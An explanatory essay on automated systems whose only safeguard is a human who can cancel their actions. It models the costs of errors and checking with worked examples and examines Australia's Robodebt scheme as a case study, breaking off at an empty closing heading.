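# Cheap, error-prone automation with a human cancel option as the only safeguard: costs, benefits and whether the check works

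## What does it mean to rely on a human to cancel?

A cancel-only system is an automated system that acts by default and has no safeguard except a person who can stop or reverse the action. Organisations use such systems because they are cheap, often knowing that the systems make mistakes, and rely on the person to catch those mistakes in time. In an invented example, a small wholesaler has a program that checks its accounts each night and lists the customers whose invoices look overdue. From eight until nine the next morning, a clerk can remove any customer whose reminder looks wrong, perhaps because the customer paid yesterday and the transfer is not yet in the books. At nine, the program emails a payment reminder to everyone still on the list.

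The wholesaler is the deployer, the organisation that decides to run the system and receives its savings. The clerk is the overseer, and the clerk's power to stop a reminder is the cancel option. The hour between eight and nine is the cancel window, which runs from when the overseer learns of an intended action until nobody can stop it.

### Approve, veto, halt

The wholesaler could instead have had the program prepare the reminders and send none until the clerk clicks "yes". Or the program could start sending as soon as it finds an overdue invoice, while the clerk watches the outbox and can press a stop button. If the clerk falls asleep, the program that needs approval sends nothing, but with the nine o'clock veto or the stop button, every customer on the list gets an email.

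The usual vocabulary for these choices comes from research on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out ten levels of automation, from level 1, where the person does everything, to level 10, where the computer acts and ignores the person. Sheridan explained in a later textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that the list was meant to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and was never meant as guidance for designers. It is still useful for describing the options. At level 5 the computer waits for approval. At level 6 it acts unless someone vetoes within a set time. At level 7 it acts and then tells the person, and at levels 8 and 9 it tells the person less and less.

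A machine that someone may halt midway belongs around level 7, but it fits poorly because the list has no place for stopping. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) notes this gap at level 6. In the 1978 wording of that level, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it", yet the accompanying table of human and computer functions includes no stop function. Most later writers reproduce a condensed list that instead gives the human "a restricted time to veto".

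The military has a clearer name for the arrangement in which a human can halt the system. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), defines "operator-supervised" systems as ones that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further input, while operators keep the ability to override them. Even so, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, people routinely conflate this category with related ones.

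Johnson and colleagues also point out that the 1978 table described "a single elemental decisive step", and that later researchers applied it to whole activities. The distinction matters in practice for AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out long chains of actions, because one agent can operate at several levels within the same minute. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends mixing levels according to risk. The agent takes routine, reversible actions, such as a web search, without asking. For medium-risk actions, it gives notice and a cancel window of perhaps 30 seconds. It waits for explicit approval before doing anything high-risk or irreversible.

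A system can also move between these tiers over time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that people cannot approve every action once chains of actions grow long, and proposes relaxing approval requirements for agents that demonstrate reliability. As its approval requirements are relaxed, an agent moves from level 5 towards levels 6 and 7. If nobody adds another safeguard, it becomes a cancel-only system without anyone having chosen that design.

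### When approval turns into a veto

Level 5 may not be much safer than level 6 in practice. An approval prompt protects the customer because the reminder isn't sent unless the clerk approves it. But suppose the clerk has 400 prompts to click through each morning, and 392 of the reminders are fine. After a few weeks, the clerk clicks "yes" out of habit. A wrong reminder then goes out unless the clerk breaks the habit to stop it, so the clerk effectively has only a veto.

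*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how users of AI agents approve prompt after prompt to keep the agent going and stop paying close attention to what they approve. The literature calls this approval fatigue. A related habit is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is evidence against it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (European Data Protection Supervisor, 2025) says that when an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated. It borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this, and advises deployers whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to treat that system as if it ran on its own.

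Requiring approval isn't fully equivalent to allowing a veto. If the clerk is off sick, messages awaiting approval stay in the queue, whereas messages awaiting a possible veto go out to customers. An approval prompt also has no official deadline. Approval therefore works better than a veto when the overseer is absent, but hardly any better when the overseer is just bored.

In all three versions the clerk can stop a reminder but cannot rewrite it. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) call this "trivial monitoring" in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*. They define it using an oracle machine, a theoretical computer that pauses at certain points to query an outside source, here the human, and continues with the answer. Under trivial monitoring, the human can prevent the machine from producing an output but cannot change what that output would be. Their example is a route planner that offers a driver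 one route to accept or reject. If the planner offered several routes, the driver's choice would determine the result. A planner that consulted the driver throughout, about when to travel and how many stops to make, would use far more of the driver's judgement.

Cancelling a reminder leaves the deployer's job undone, and if the customer owed a different sum, someone still has to write the right letter. But cancelling takes less work than correcting. The clerk only has to recognise a wrong reminder, which is easier than compiling the whole list unaided, and this is much of the reason the check takes so little effort.

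### Who holds the cancel option

The wholesaler pays its clerk to look at the list, and most writing on oversight is about this kind of arrangement. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity that an organisation has to assign to particular people and train them to do. They distinguish real-time checking of single outputs from slower kinds of oversight, in which developers or compliance officers study a system's behaviour across many outputs and have it retrained or redesigned. A cancel-only system has only real-time checking.

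No one is assigned to oversee much of today's AI software, so the user has to decide when to cancel. Someone using an agent must pursue their own goal while judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the burden of oversight now rests almost entirely on users, while the tools they would need for it are virtually absent.

The deployer can also give the cancel option to the person affected. Suppose the wholesaler dismisses the clerk and instead emails its customers that it will take the money from their accounts on Friday unless they object. The customer knows better than anyone whether the invoice is already paid, and has the strongest reason to care. But the customer can't see how the program works and may never open the email. Customers who do owe the money also have a reason to object. The wholesaler pays nothing for this checking, but its quality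 depends on which customers read their email.

### What a cancellation needs

Having the option to cancel does not by itself make someone an effective overseer. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that an overseer is effective only with the causal power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the right intentions. More specifically, for a single cancellation, the overseer needs notice, time, information, ability, authority, a motive, and a stop that takes effect.

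The human needs notice before the act and enough time to respond. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes the exchange as "notification rather than control" if an agent has already done something irreversible by the time it asks. If the clerk has one hour to check 400 reminders, each gets nine seconds. Chiodo and colleagues list late notice and too little reaction time among the failures of process and workflow, separately from failures of the human. That seems right, since the clerk can't get more time by being more diligent.

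The check also depends on what the clerk can see in those nine seconds. A list of only names and amounts won't show yesterday's transfer. Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge to recognise the risk and know which action would avert it. Ability includes both the skill to read a ledger and the capacity to keep paying attention. Their example is a person supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. They treat wandering attention as a question of self-control, though the fault plainly lies with the job.

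Operators may lack the authority to cancel even where the organisation chart shows that they have it. The EDPS notes that they may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. It also cites the algorithm that the UK exams regulator used to set grades in 2020. An external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied it. Operators who have the authority may still lack a motive to use it. For example, a clerk whose manager counts reminders sent per morning has a reason to let doubtful ones through. Finally, the stop has to work. Sterz and colleagues describe "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that malfunctions or a workplace that routinely disregards the overseer's interventions.

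European law covers part of this list. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to understand the system, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override a decision, and stop the system "in a safe state". The article sets no minimum time for a decision and does not address the overseer's motives. These duties do not bind anyone yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

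A cancellation fails if any one of the seven conditions fails. Suppose each holds nine times out of ten, independently of the others. The chance that all seven hold is then 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 48%, so an office could miss about half of its errors even though each condition usually holds. In a real office, the failures are probably not independent but cluster, with several conditions failing together on busy mornings.

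### Counting the errors

A few quantities are enough to describe any such system. The error rate, q, is the share of the machine's actions that are wrong before any human check. The catch rate, s, is the share of those wrong actions that the overseer cancels. Wrong actions that nobody cancels are escaped errors. They occur at a rate of q(1 − s), and each causes a loss of c. The overseer can also make a false cancel, which is cancelling a right action, and f is the share of right actions cancelled. The cancellation rate across all actions, right and wrong, is qs + (1 − q)f.

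If the wholesaler's program tries to send 10,000 reminders over a few months with an error rate (q) of 2%, it makes 200 errors. If the clerk catches half of them (s = 50%), the other 100 get through, which is 1% of all the reminders. The full account below also includes a false-cancel rate of 1%.

| | Clerk cancels | Reminder goes out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reminders | 100 | 100 (escaped errors) | 200 |
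| Right reminders | 98 (false cancels) | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Total | 198 | 9,802 | 10,000 |

Nearly half of the clerk's cancellations are mistakes, even though the clerk wrongly stops only one in a hundred correct reminders, because correct reminders far outnumber incorrect ones.

The same effect works on the program through the base rate, which is how common what a system is meant to detect is among all the cases it examines. Suppose those 10,000 reminders came from 100,000 invoices, of which 9,800 were overdue. The program flagged all of these, along with 200 of the 90,200 that were not. Now suppose its customers pay more reliably, and only 980 of 100,000 invoices are overdue. The program still wrongly flags the same proportion of invoices that aren't overdue, so about 220 of its 1,200 reminders are wrong. The error rate has risen from 2% to about 18% with no change to the software.

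Whether the system is worth using depends on whether the savings on 10,000 reminders exceed 100 times c, and on whether the party that keeps the savings also bears c. The 50% catch rate above is invented, so a deployer has to measure the real one. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* advises measuring detection, the quality of interventions and the outcome of recovery, rather than merely noting that an approval widget exists. The catch rate may also fall over time. Mitchell and colleagues argue that prolonged use of AI systems erodes the skills needed to oversee them. If they are right, a rate measured in a clerk's first month will overstate the rate in the second year.

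## When is a cheap, error-prone system worth running?

A cancel-only system is worth running when its total cost, including the cost of its mistakes, is lower than that of the alternative. For the wholesaler, the alternative is a clerk who writes every reminder by hand. Clerks make mistakes too, so the comparison has to include the cost of errors on both sides.

### Two bills for the same reminder

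Suppose the clerk earns $30 an hour and takes twenty minutes to go through one account and write the reminder. The hand cost, h, is then $10. The clerk gets some of these reminders wrong, and e stands for this human error rate. If each wrong reminder costs c, a reminder written by hand costs on average:

h + ec

The machine's bill has more lines. Running the program costs m per reminder, and the overseer's time costs v. When the clerk cancels a wrong reminder, someone still has to write the right one, at a repair cost of R. The clerk rightly cancels a share qs of all reminders, so repairs add qsR to the average. False cancels create the same rework on a share (1 − q)f of reminders. Escaped errors add q(1 − s)c. The total is:

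m + v + qsR + (1 − q)fR + q(1 − s)c

The wholesaler should run the program if this second sum is lower than the first. In both sums, c is the entire loss from an error, whoever suffers it. A deployer that doesn't bear that loss will be tempted to enter a smaller number.

Say the program costs 10 cents a reminder and gets 5% wrong, while the clerk working by hand gets 1% wrong. Checking takes the clerk one minute per reminder, which costs 50 cents, and redoing a cancelled one costs the usual $10. To keep things simple, assume the clerk never cancels a correct reminder and redone reminders are always right.

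If the clerk is bored and catches only 14% of the errors, repairs average 7 cents per reminder. The program then costs 67 cents per reminder, not counting escaped errors, which is $9.33 less than writing it by hand. But 4.3% of the program's reminders are now wrong and uncancelled, compared with 1% before. That is an extra 0.033 errors per reminder, so the program is worth running only if an escaped error costs less than about $283 ($9.33 divided by 0.033). Annoying a customer who paid yesterday probably costs less than that, but losing the customer may well cost more.

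If the clerk catches 90%, the repair cost rises to 45 cents and the total to $1.05. Only 0.5% of reminders are now errors the clerk misses, half the error rate of the clerk working by hand. The program has lower labour costs and lets through fewer errors, so it is worth running however expensive an error is.

| Share of errors caught | Cost per reminder before escaped errors | Escaped errors per 1,000 reminders | Program pays if an error costs less than |
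|---|---|---|---|
| No check at all | $0.10 | 50 | $248 |
| 14% | $0.67 | 43 | $283 |
| 50% | $0.85 | 25 | $610 |
| 80% | $1.00 | 10 | any amount |
| 90% | $1.05 | 5 | any amount |
| Written by hand | $10.00 | 10 | |

A clerk who catches 14% of errors raises the wholesaler's limit only slightly, from $248 with no check to $283. Halving the program's running cost would move the $283 limit by less than two dollars, while raising the catch rate from 14% to 50% would more than double it. False cancels matter less, as long as the only harm they do is rework. If the same clerk also stopped one correct reminder in ten, the limit would fall from $283 to about $254.

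This kind of sum has an ancestor in research on automation. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, gave a criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should watch for failures. They used expected value, which weights each outcome by its probability. Their method needs the prior probability of a failure, and the rates at which the person and the machine each miss real failures and raise false alarms. It also needs the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions. If p is the probability of a failure, and the costs are measured relative to a correct decision, the expected loss from either candidate is:

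p × (miss rate) × (cost of a miss) + (1 − p) × (false alarm rate) × (cost of a false alarm)

A task should go to whichever has the lower expected loss, the automatic system or a person. For example, suppose a failure occurs once in 1,000 checks, a miss costs $1,000 and a false alarm costs $10. An automatic alarm misses 1% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of normal cases. A person misses 20% of failures but raises a false alarm in only 0.5% of normal cases. The alarm's expected loss is 51 cents per check and the person's is 25 cents, so the person should do the checks despite missing twenty times as many failures. If failures become ten times as common, the alarm's expected loss rises to 60 cents and the person's to $2.05, so the alarm should do them, even though the error rates of both are unchanged.

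The deployment formula keeps this method, adds the cost of labour, and has the person check the machine's work instead of replacing the machine. Zanardelli (2025), in *Navigating the safe harbor paradox in human-machine systems*, simulated tasks done by people alone, machines alone, and the two together. On complex tasks, the combination could produce the most economic value, but only when the person and the machine improved on each other's work. Otherwise it could do worse than either alone, because the gains didn't cover the added costs. The simulations don't show how often this happens in real offices. The formula includes the same risk, because the wholesaler pays v on every reminder, whether or not the clerk catches anything.

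### The case for running it

Anyone who refuses a machine because of its 5% error rate gets the clerk's errors instead. At a catch rate of 90%, the wholesaler's customers receive half as many wrong reminders as they did when the clerk wrote every one, and each reminder costs about a tenth as much in labour and computing. The clerk's own 1% error rate is easy to overlook because offices that have always worked by hand may never have measured it. Sheridan and Parasuraman's criterion includes the human's miss rate, so anyone who uses it has to make the comparison.

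The person's contribution may also shrink as machines improve. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who make decisions with AI advice but combine it imperfectly with what they already know. If the AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it, letting the AI decide alone eventually becomes the better choice in the model. The paper also cites earlier studies of real settings in which full automation did better than people and AI together. The model covers advice rather than cancelling, but it is relevant to the same concern that a human check's drawbacks can outweigh its benefits.

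A cheap system may also serve people who would otherwise get nothing. Suppose a charity could translate official letters for recent immigrants. A translator costs $10 a letter, and the average translation is worth $5 to the person who gets it, so nobody translates the letters. A program with the same costs and error rates as the wholesaler's can translate each one for 60 cents, including a minute of checking. The charity doesn't send the translations that its overseer cancels. Ninety-five letters in 100 are translated correctly, which is worth an average of $4.75 per letter.

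This is a good argument for deployment, but the harm from each error has to be lower than one might expect. At a catch rate of 14%, the charity should run the program only while a wrong translation does less than about $97 of damage, compared with $283 for the wholesaler. The charity's limit is lower because its alternative is to do nothing, so the program saves no labour and its errors don't replace any existing mistranslations. A family that acts on a wrong court date could easily lose more than $97.

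### When the average misleads

Everything in the formula is an average per action. Two systems with the same averages can still be very different things to run.

Suppose one program makes scattered errors, getting about 20 of each morning's 400 reminders wrong. Another is perfect on 95 mornings out of 100, but on the other five it misreads the date column and gets all 400 wrong. Both have an error rate of 5%, so the formula gives the same result for both. A trial may not reveal the difference either. If the bad mornings fall at random, a thirty-day trial of the second program has a 21% chance of including none of them. The wholesaler would then have checked 12,000 reminders, found no errors, and concluded that the error rate was close to zero.

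Human mistakes cluster less, because ten clerks are unlikely to misread the same column on the same morning. But 400 identical mistakes are much easier to notice than 20 scattered ones, and the clerk can cancel them all at once. This works only if the clerk has an independent way to see that the dates are wrong. A clerk who checks the list against the same faulty ledger that the program read will miss the mistakes, because the dates will match.

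Amin and colleagues measure this as information overlap, the fraction of the AI's information that is redundant given what the person already knows. People in their model treat the AI's advice as independent evidence even when it comes from the same sources as their own, so they count the shared evidence twice. When the overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes their decisions worse than having no AI. A catch rate measured on scattered errors could therefore be useless for predicting how well the clerk will do when the ledger is corrupt.

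The average cost of an error can mislead in a similar way. In a system that handles something more dangerous than invoices, 99,999 of every 100,000 escaped errors might cost $20 and the remaining one $50 million. The average is about $520, well above the $283 limit, so if the other figures from the example stay the same, the system isn't worth running. But a deployer who added up the damage from the first 1,000 escaped errors would have a 99% chance of seeing only $20 losses. Collecting even that much evidence would take about 23,000 actions, so the system would look worth running for a long time.

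Even if the system comes out ahead on average, a single $50 million loss could bankrupt the deployer before it collects the savings that were supposed to cover that loss. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss decision criteria other than expected value, and a deployer that couldn't survive its worst case has good reason to use one. It might, for example, refuse any system whose largest possible loss exceeds what it can pay.

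Irreversible harm is a further problem because money may not repair it. If a wrong reminder goes out, the wholesaler can apologise the next day, which is partly why c is small. When an action can't be undone, the cancel window is the last chance to prevent the harm. It's also harder to learn by trial whether such a system is worth running. A deployer who tries a system with reversible errors and finds that the sums were wrong can switch it off and compensate people. After a fatal error, switching the system off can prevent further deaths, but the deployer can't compensate the person who died.

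### More cases, more errors

Lower costs also let a deployer take on more work. The wholesaler might chase only its larger debts at $10 a reminder, but it can chase all of them at 60 cents.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, calculates undetected errors as the volume of output times the error rate times the share of errors that reviewers miss. Suppose the wholesaler's program starts by preparing 10,000 reminders a year, 5% of them are wrong, and the clerk catches 50% of the errors, so 250 wrong reminders get through. A few years later, only 2% are wrong, but the program prepares 40,000 a year. At the same catch rate, 400 get through, which is 60% more than before even though the error rate has fallen by more than half. If the clerk has the same hours to check four times as many reminders, the catch rate will probably fall too. At a catch rate of 20%, 640 would get through.

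Naito uses this to answer people who accept a nominal human check as long as AI errs less than humans do. Naito argues that when errors cause severe or irreversible harm, the absolute number of serious failures is what matters. That seems too strong as a general rule, since the extra 30,000 reminders also bring in money, and a hospital that treats more patients will make more mistakes without being worse. The argument is stronger when the people harmed are not the ones who benefit.

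Hiring more reviewers may not keep up with the workload. In Naito's model, if the checking workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by only 2.6 years. Naito describes the underlying limit as an uncalibrated hypothesis, and it applies where anyone may submit material, as in patent offices. The Japan Patent Office, for example, received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the previous month, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

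An organisation looking for debts, fraud or disease will start with the most suspicious cases if it can afford to check only a few. When checking becomes cheap, it also checks less suspicious cases, where the base rate is lower and a larger share of its accusations are wrong, as with the wholesaler's more reliable customers. Results from the first few thousand cases are then a poor guide to the next few hundred thousand.

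### Robodebt

Australia's government made this mistake, and several of the others, in a scheme known as Robodebt. Between 2015 and 2019, its Department of Human Services used an automated process to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), examined how the scheme came about and what it cost.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. The department had the earnings that recipients had declared for each fortnight, and the tax office had the totals that employers had paid them over a year. The program spread the annual figure evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared, as the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out. If the average was higher, the program treated the difference as under-reported income.

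A student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then stop work, claim benefits and truthfully declare no income. Averaging spreads the annual total of A$26,000 evenly, giving A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the thirteen in which the student earned nothing. The program then counts those thirteen declarations as false and calculates a debt.

The department had compared tax records with declarations for years, but staff used to investigate the differences. According to the inquiry's overview, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), they reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the highest likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to give details. Under the new scheme, the department planned 866,857 reviews covering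 three financial years and aimed to remove its staff from the process as far as possible. By late 2016 it was sending 20,000 notices a week, about as many as the number of files it had previously reviewed in a year.

The check passed to the recipients. A letter told them to go online and explain the discrepancy. If they didn't, or if the department didn't accept their answer, the program averaged their income, raised a debt and could add a 10% penalty. Recipients therefore held something close to a cancel option over their own debts, and they had every motive to use it. They lacked nearly everything else that a cancellation needs:

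- The letters went to addresses that could be years old, so some people first heard of their debt from a debt collector.
- The department asked for details of earnings from as long as five years earlier, though its own website had told people to keep payslips for only six months.
- Staff deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters, to push people towards the website.
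- People who logged on and confirmed their annual total had no warning that the program would average it and use it against them.

Pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40% of recipients made contact. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

The department also had good evidence about the error rate before it started. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) describes an internal analysis from 2014, in which just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff calculated by hand. If q is the share of debts with the wrong amount, q was therefore about 0.95. The share of people who owed nothing could be lower, because a debt can be wrong by a small amount. Even if everyone who made contact had their debt corrected,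 a catch rate of 40% would have left 57% of all debts wrong.

The proposal Cabinet approved in March 2015 did not mention averaging, and it falsely said that the way income was assessed would not change. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned in 2014 that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the law. In 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled that department while the proposal was being prepared, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017. The commission found no corrupt conduct by the four other people it investigated.

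Cabinet saw a forecast that the package containing Robodebt would save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through the scheme. The government later extended the scheme to further years, and AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down* gives the total intended saving as A$4.7 billion. The scheme actually saved an estimated A$406 million and cost A$971 million to build, run, suspend and wind back, according to the inquiry's totals, which the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, reads out in the Department of Social Services' transcript *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*.

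| Entry | A$ million |
|---|---|
| Savings forecast in 2015 for the whole package, over five years | 1,700 |
| Savings delivered | 406 |
| Cost of building, running, suspending and winding back the scheme | 971 |
| Net cost, as the inquiry estimated it in 2023 | 565 |
| Debts unlawfully raised | 1,760 |
| First class action settlement, distributed in 2022 | 112 |
| Second settlement, approved in 2026, including costs (maximum) | 548.5 |

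The savings fell short partly because the department had overestimated both the number of debts and their average size. It had assumed that the hundreds of thousands of unreviewed discrepancies were worth about as much as the ones staff used to pick out, but the Royal Commission thought the old reviews had probably already found most of the money. The labour savings also failed to appear. The department had taken work away from compliance officers and planned for labour costs close to zero, but the online system worked so badly that it had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to handle enquiries.

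The government then refunded the money it had wrongly recovered, which AAP put at more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each, and cancelled the remaining debts. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* (updated October 2026) records that members of a class action received A$112 million in 2022. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a second settlement, with A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) shows that A$71.25 million of the compensation was to go to the company that funded the litigation.

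Adding the second settlement to the inquiry's net cost gives a loss of about A$1.1 billion on a scheme meant to save money. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, which appears to combine the two settlements with the A$1.76 billion of debts that the government refunded or cancelled. Giving back money that people never owed is a loss compared with the forecast, but it isn't a cost in the way that paying contractors is.

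Neither total includes most of the harm. The inquiry did not estimate the wider costs to society. It heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after the scheme pursued them for debts, and it knew of a third death that appeared to result from one of the scheme's letters. The second settlement allows claims by bereaved relatives and caps compensation for personal injury at A$50,000. The lawyers administering it expect to start paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028, more than eight years after the government stopped relying on averaging alone.

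The scheme was also illegal, which the deployment formula does not account for, so a better estimate of q or c would not have made it acceptable. Accurate estimates might still have stopped it on grounds of cost, the only thing its designers cared about. The Royal Commission recommended that departments record the basis for every assumption behind a forecast of this kind, including the source of the data, and give it to the Department of Finance for testing. Under such a rule, someone outside the department might have asked how often averaging gave the right answer.

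## How much human checking is worth paying for?

In the wholesaler's sums, the clerk spends one minute checking each reminder. A longer check catches more errors but takes more of the clerk's time, so there is a best length, which is zero if the machine is accurate enough.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out this best length. Suppose the wholesaler also has a program that orders stock. Each evening the orders go to suppliers unless the clerk cancels them, and a share q of them are wrong. If an order contains a mistake, the clerk takes κ (kappa) minutes on average to find it. Lijo assumes that a mistake the clerk hasn't found yet is as likely to turn up in the next minute as it was in the first. The chance of finding it within V minutes is then:

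s = 1 − exp(−V/κ)

In Lijo's example κ is 5, so five minutes of checking finds 63% of mistakes, ten minutes finds 86% and fifteen finds 95%.

Lijo counts every cost in minutes. A mistake that the clerk finds takes R minutes to put right, and one that escapes costs c minutes later on. The average cost per order is:

V + qsR + q(1 − s)c

This is the machine's total from the wholesaler's calculation, excluding false cancels and the cost of running the program. In the example, R is 10 and c is 600, so a wrong order that reaches the supplier takes ten hours to undo.

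Finding a mistake therefore saves c − R, or 590 minutes. After V minutes, each further minute of checking saves q(c − R)/κ × exp(−V/κ) minutes on average. The clerk should stop when this falls to one, because from then on checking costs more time than it saves. Solving for V gives the best length:

V* = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

If q is below the checking threshold q†, even the first moment of checking isn't worth the time, and V* is zero. Here q† is 5/590, or about 0.85%.

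If 5% of orders are wrong and nobody checks them, mistakes waste an average of 30 minutes per order. The best check takes 8.9 minutes and reduces the total, including checking time, to 14.4 minutes, a saving of 15.6 minutes per order.

| Orders that are wrong | Best length of check | Errors caught | Escaped errors per 1,000 orders | Saved per order by checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 min | 96% | 8.5 | 97.2 min |
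| 10% | 12.3 min | 92% | 8.5 | 41.7 min |
| 5% | 8.9 min | 83% | 8.5 | 15.6 min |
| 2% | 4.3 min | 58% | 8.5 | 2.5 min |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 15% | 8.5 | 0.07 min |
| 0.5% | no check | none | 5 | nothing |

The mathematics comes from the Second World War, when the US Navy had to divide limited search hours across a large area of sea to find submarines. In Koopman's (1957) general solution, the searcher puts effort only where the target is likely enough to be, and leaves every searched area with the same chance of a missed target. Lijo's model is the case with a single area.

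### Why the option loses its value early

When the error rate falls from 5% to 1%, there are a fifth as many mistakes, but the check saves less than a two-hundredth as much time. At 1%, the wholesaler still loses six minutes per order to mistakes if nobody checks, and the best possible check saves about four seconds of that.

At an error rate of 1%, the clerk has to read 100 orders on average to come across one mistake, and spotting it takes as long as before. The first moments of checking save only 1.18 minutes for each minute spent, compared with 5.9 at an error rate of 5%, and within fifty seconds further checking no longer saves more time than it takes. At the threshold, more than eight orders in 1,000 are still wrong, but looking for them takes more time than it saves.

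Lijo's model also leaves out false cancels. If the clerk wrongly cancels 1% of the correct orders and each takes ten minutes to redo, that adds 0.1 minutes per order, more than the 0.07 minutes the check saves at an error rate of 1%. In practice, the error rate therefore has to be somewhat higher than 0.85% for checking to be worthwhile.

A short cancel window can reduce the value of the cancel option further. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests a 30-second window for medium-risk actions, which would let the clerk catch at most 10% of mistakes. At a 5% error rate, the check would then save 2.3 minutes per order instead of 15.6.

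A machine with a 0.5% error rate is not necessarily safe, because the threshold depends on c, the time lost to an escaped error. If c is 6,000 minutes instead of 600, the threshold falls to 0.08%. A deployer who has never seen the rare, very damaging error will underestimate c and stop checking too early.

### A better machine, the same number of mistakes

As long as the error rate is above the threshold, 8.5 wrong orders per 1,000 reach suppliers however good the program is, because the clerk always stops checking when the chance of a remaining mistake falls to 0.85%. A better program only reduces checking time, by three and a half minutes per order if the error rate falls from 10% to 5%.

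The wholesaler could keep the old 12.3-minute check after the program improves. That would halve the number of escaped errors but add about one minute net per order. An organisation that isn't sure of its figure for c might reasonably accept the extra time, especially if other people suffer from the mistakes.

Making orders easier to check lets fewer errors through without that extra cost. If the program showed the sales figures behind each order and the clerk found mistakes in half the time, the threshold would also halve, and 4.2 wrong orders per 1,000 would get through. At an error rate of 5%, the best checking time would fall to 6.2 minutes. At 1%, it would rise from 0.8 minutes to 2.1, because checking would go from barely worthwhile to clearly worthwhile.

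*The Checking Problem* (2026) advises buyers at regulated firms to ask vendors whether a tool can detect its own errors and whether anyone can trace its citations, because these determine how long a review takes and almost no pilot reports them. If someone reviews every output, a tool still pays for itself when checking is much faster than doing the work, as in copying fields from a form, but not when checking takes nearly as long as deciding, as in work that is mostly judgement.

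Review also limits how much time any tool can save. Lijo cites an example from GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, where an expert needs 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review a draft. If an expert reviews every draft, the work can go at most 3.7 times as fast, even if the model produces perfect drafts instantly.

### Trusting the machine too much

The clerk has to guess the program's error rate, and even showing that it is below 0.85% would take 352 audited orders in a row without a mistake. Suppose the clerk believes that the program makes m times fewer errors than it does. The clerk will stop checking too soon, and as long as the clerk still checks at all, m times as many errors will escape. Lijo shows that the average loss per order is:

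κ(m − 1 − ln m)

The clerk saves κ ln m minutes of checking but loses κ(m − 1) minutes to the extra escaped errors. If 5% of orders are wrong and the clerk believes only 2.5% are, m is 2. The clerk saves 3.5 minutes and loses 5, for a net loss of 1.5 minutes per order.

Larger misjudgements waste much more time. At an error rate of 20%, a clerk who believes it is 2% saves 11.5 minutes of checking but loses 45, a net loss of 33.5 minutes. A clerk who is ten times too suspicious loses only 7 minutes, so trusting the program too little wastes much less time than trusting it too much. If the real rate is 5% and the clerk believes it is 0.5%, which is below the threshold, the clerk doesn't check anything and the wholesaler loses the 15.6 minutes that a check would have saved.

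The wholesaler may not notice this, because the clerk's timesheet shows the saved minutes the same day, while a wrong order turns up later and perhaps in another department.

Lijo finds a similar pattern in an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave management consultants a task that the AI model GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants working without the model took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the task right. Those with GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60% got it right. Using the model was worthwhile only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to undo. The consultants may have trusted the model too much, or they may have judged it correctly and decided that an experimental task wasn't worth much checking.

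### Reading from top to bottom

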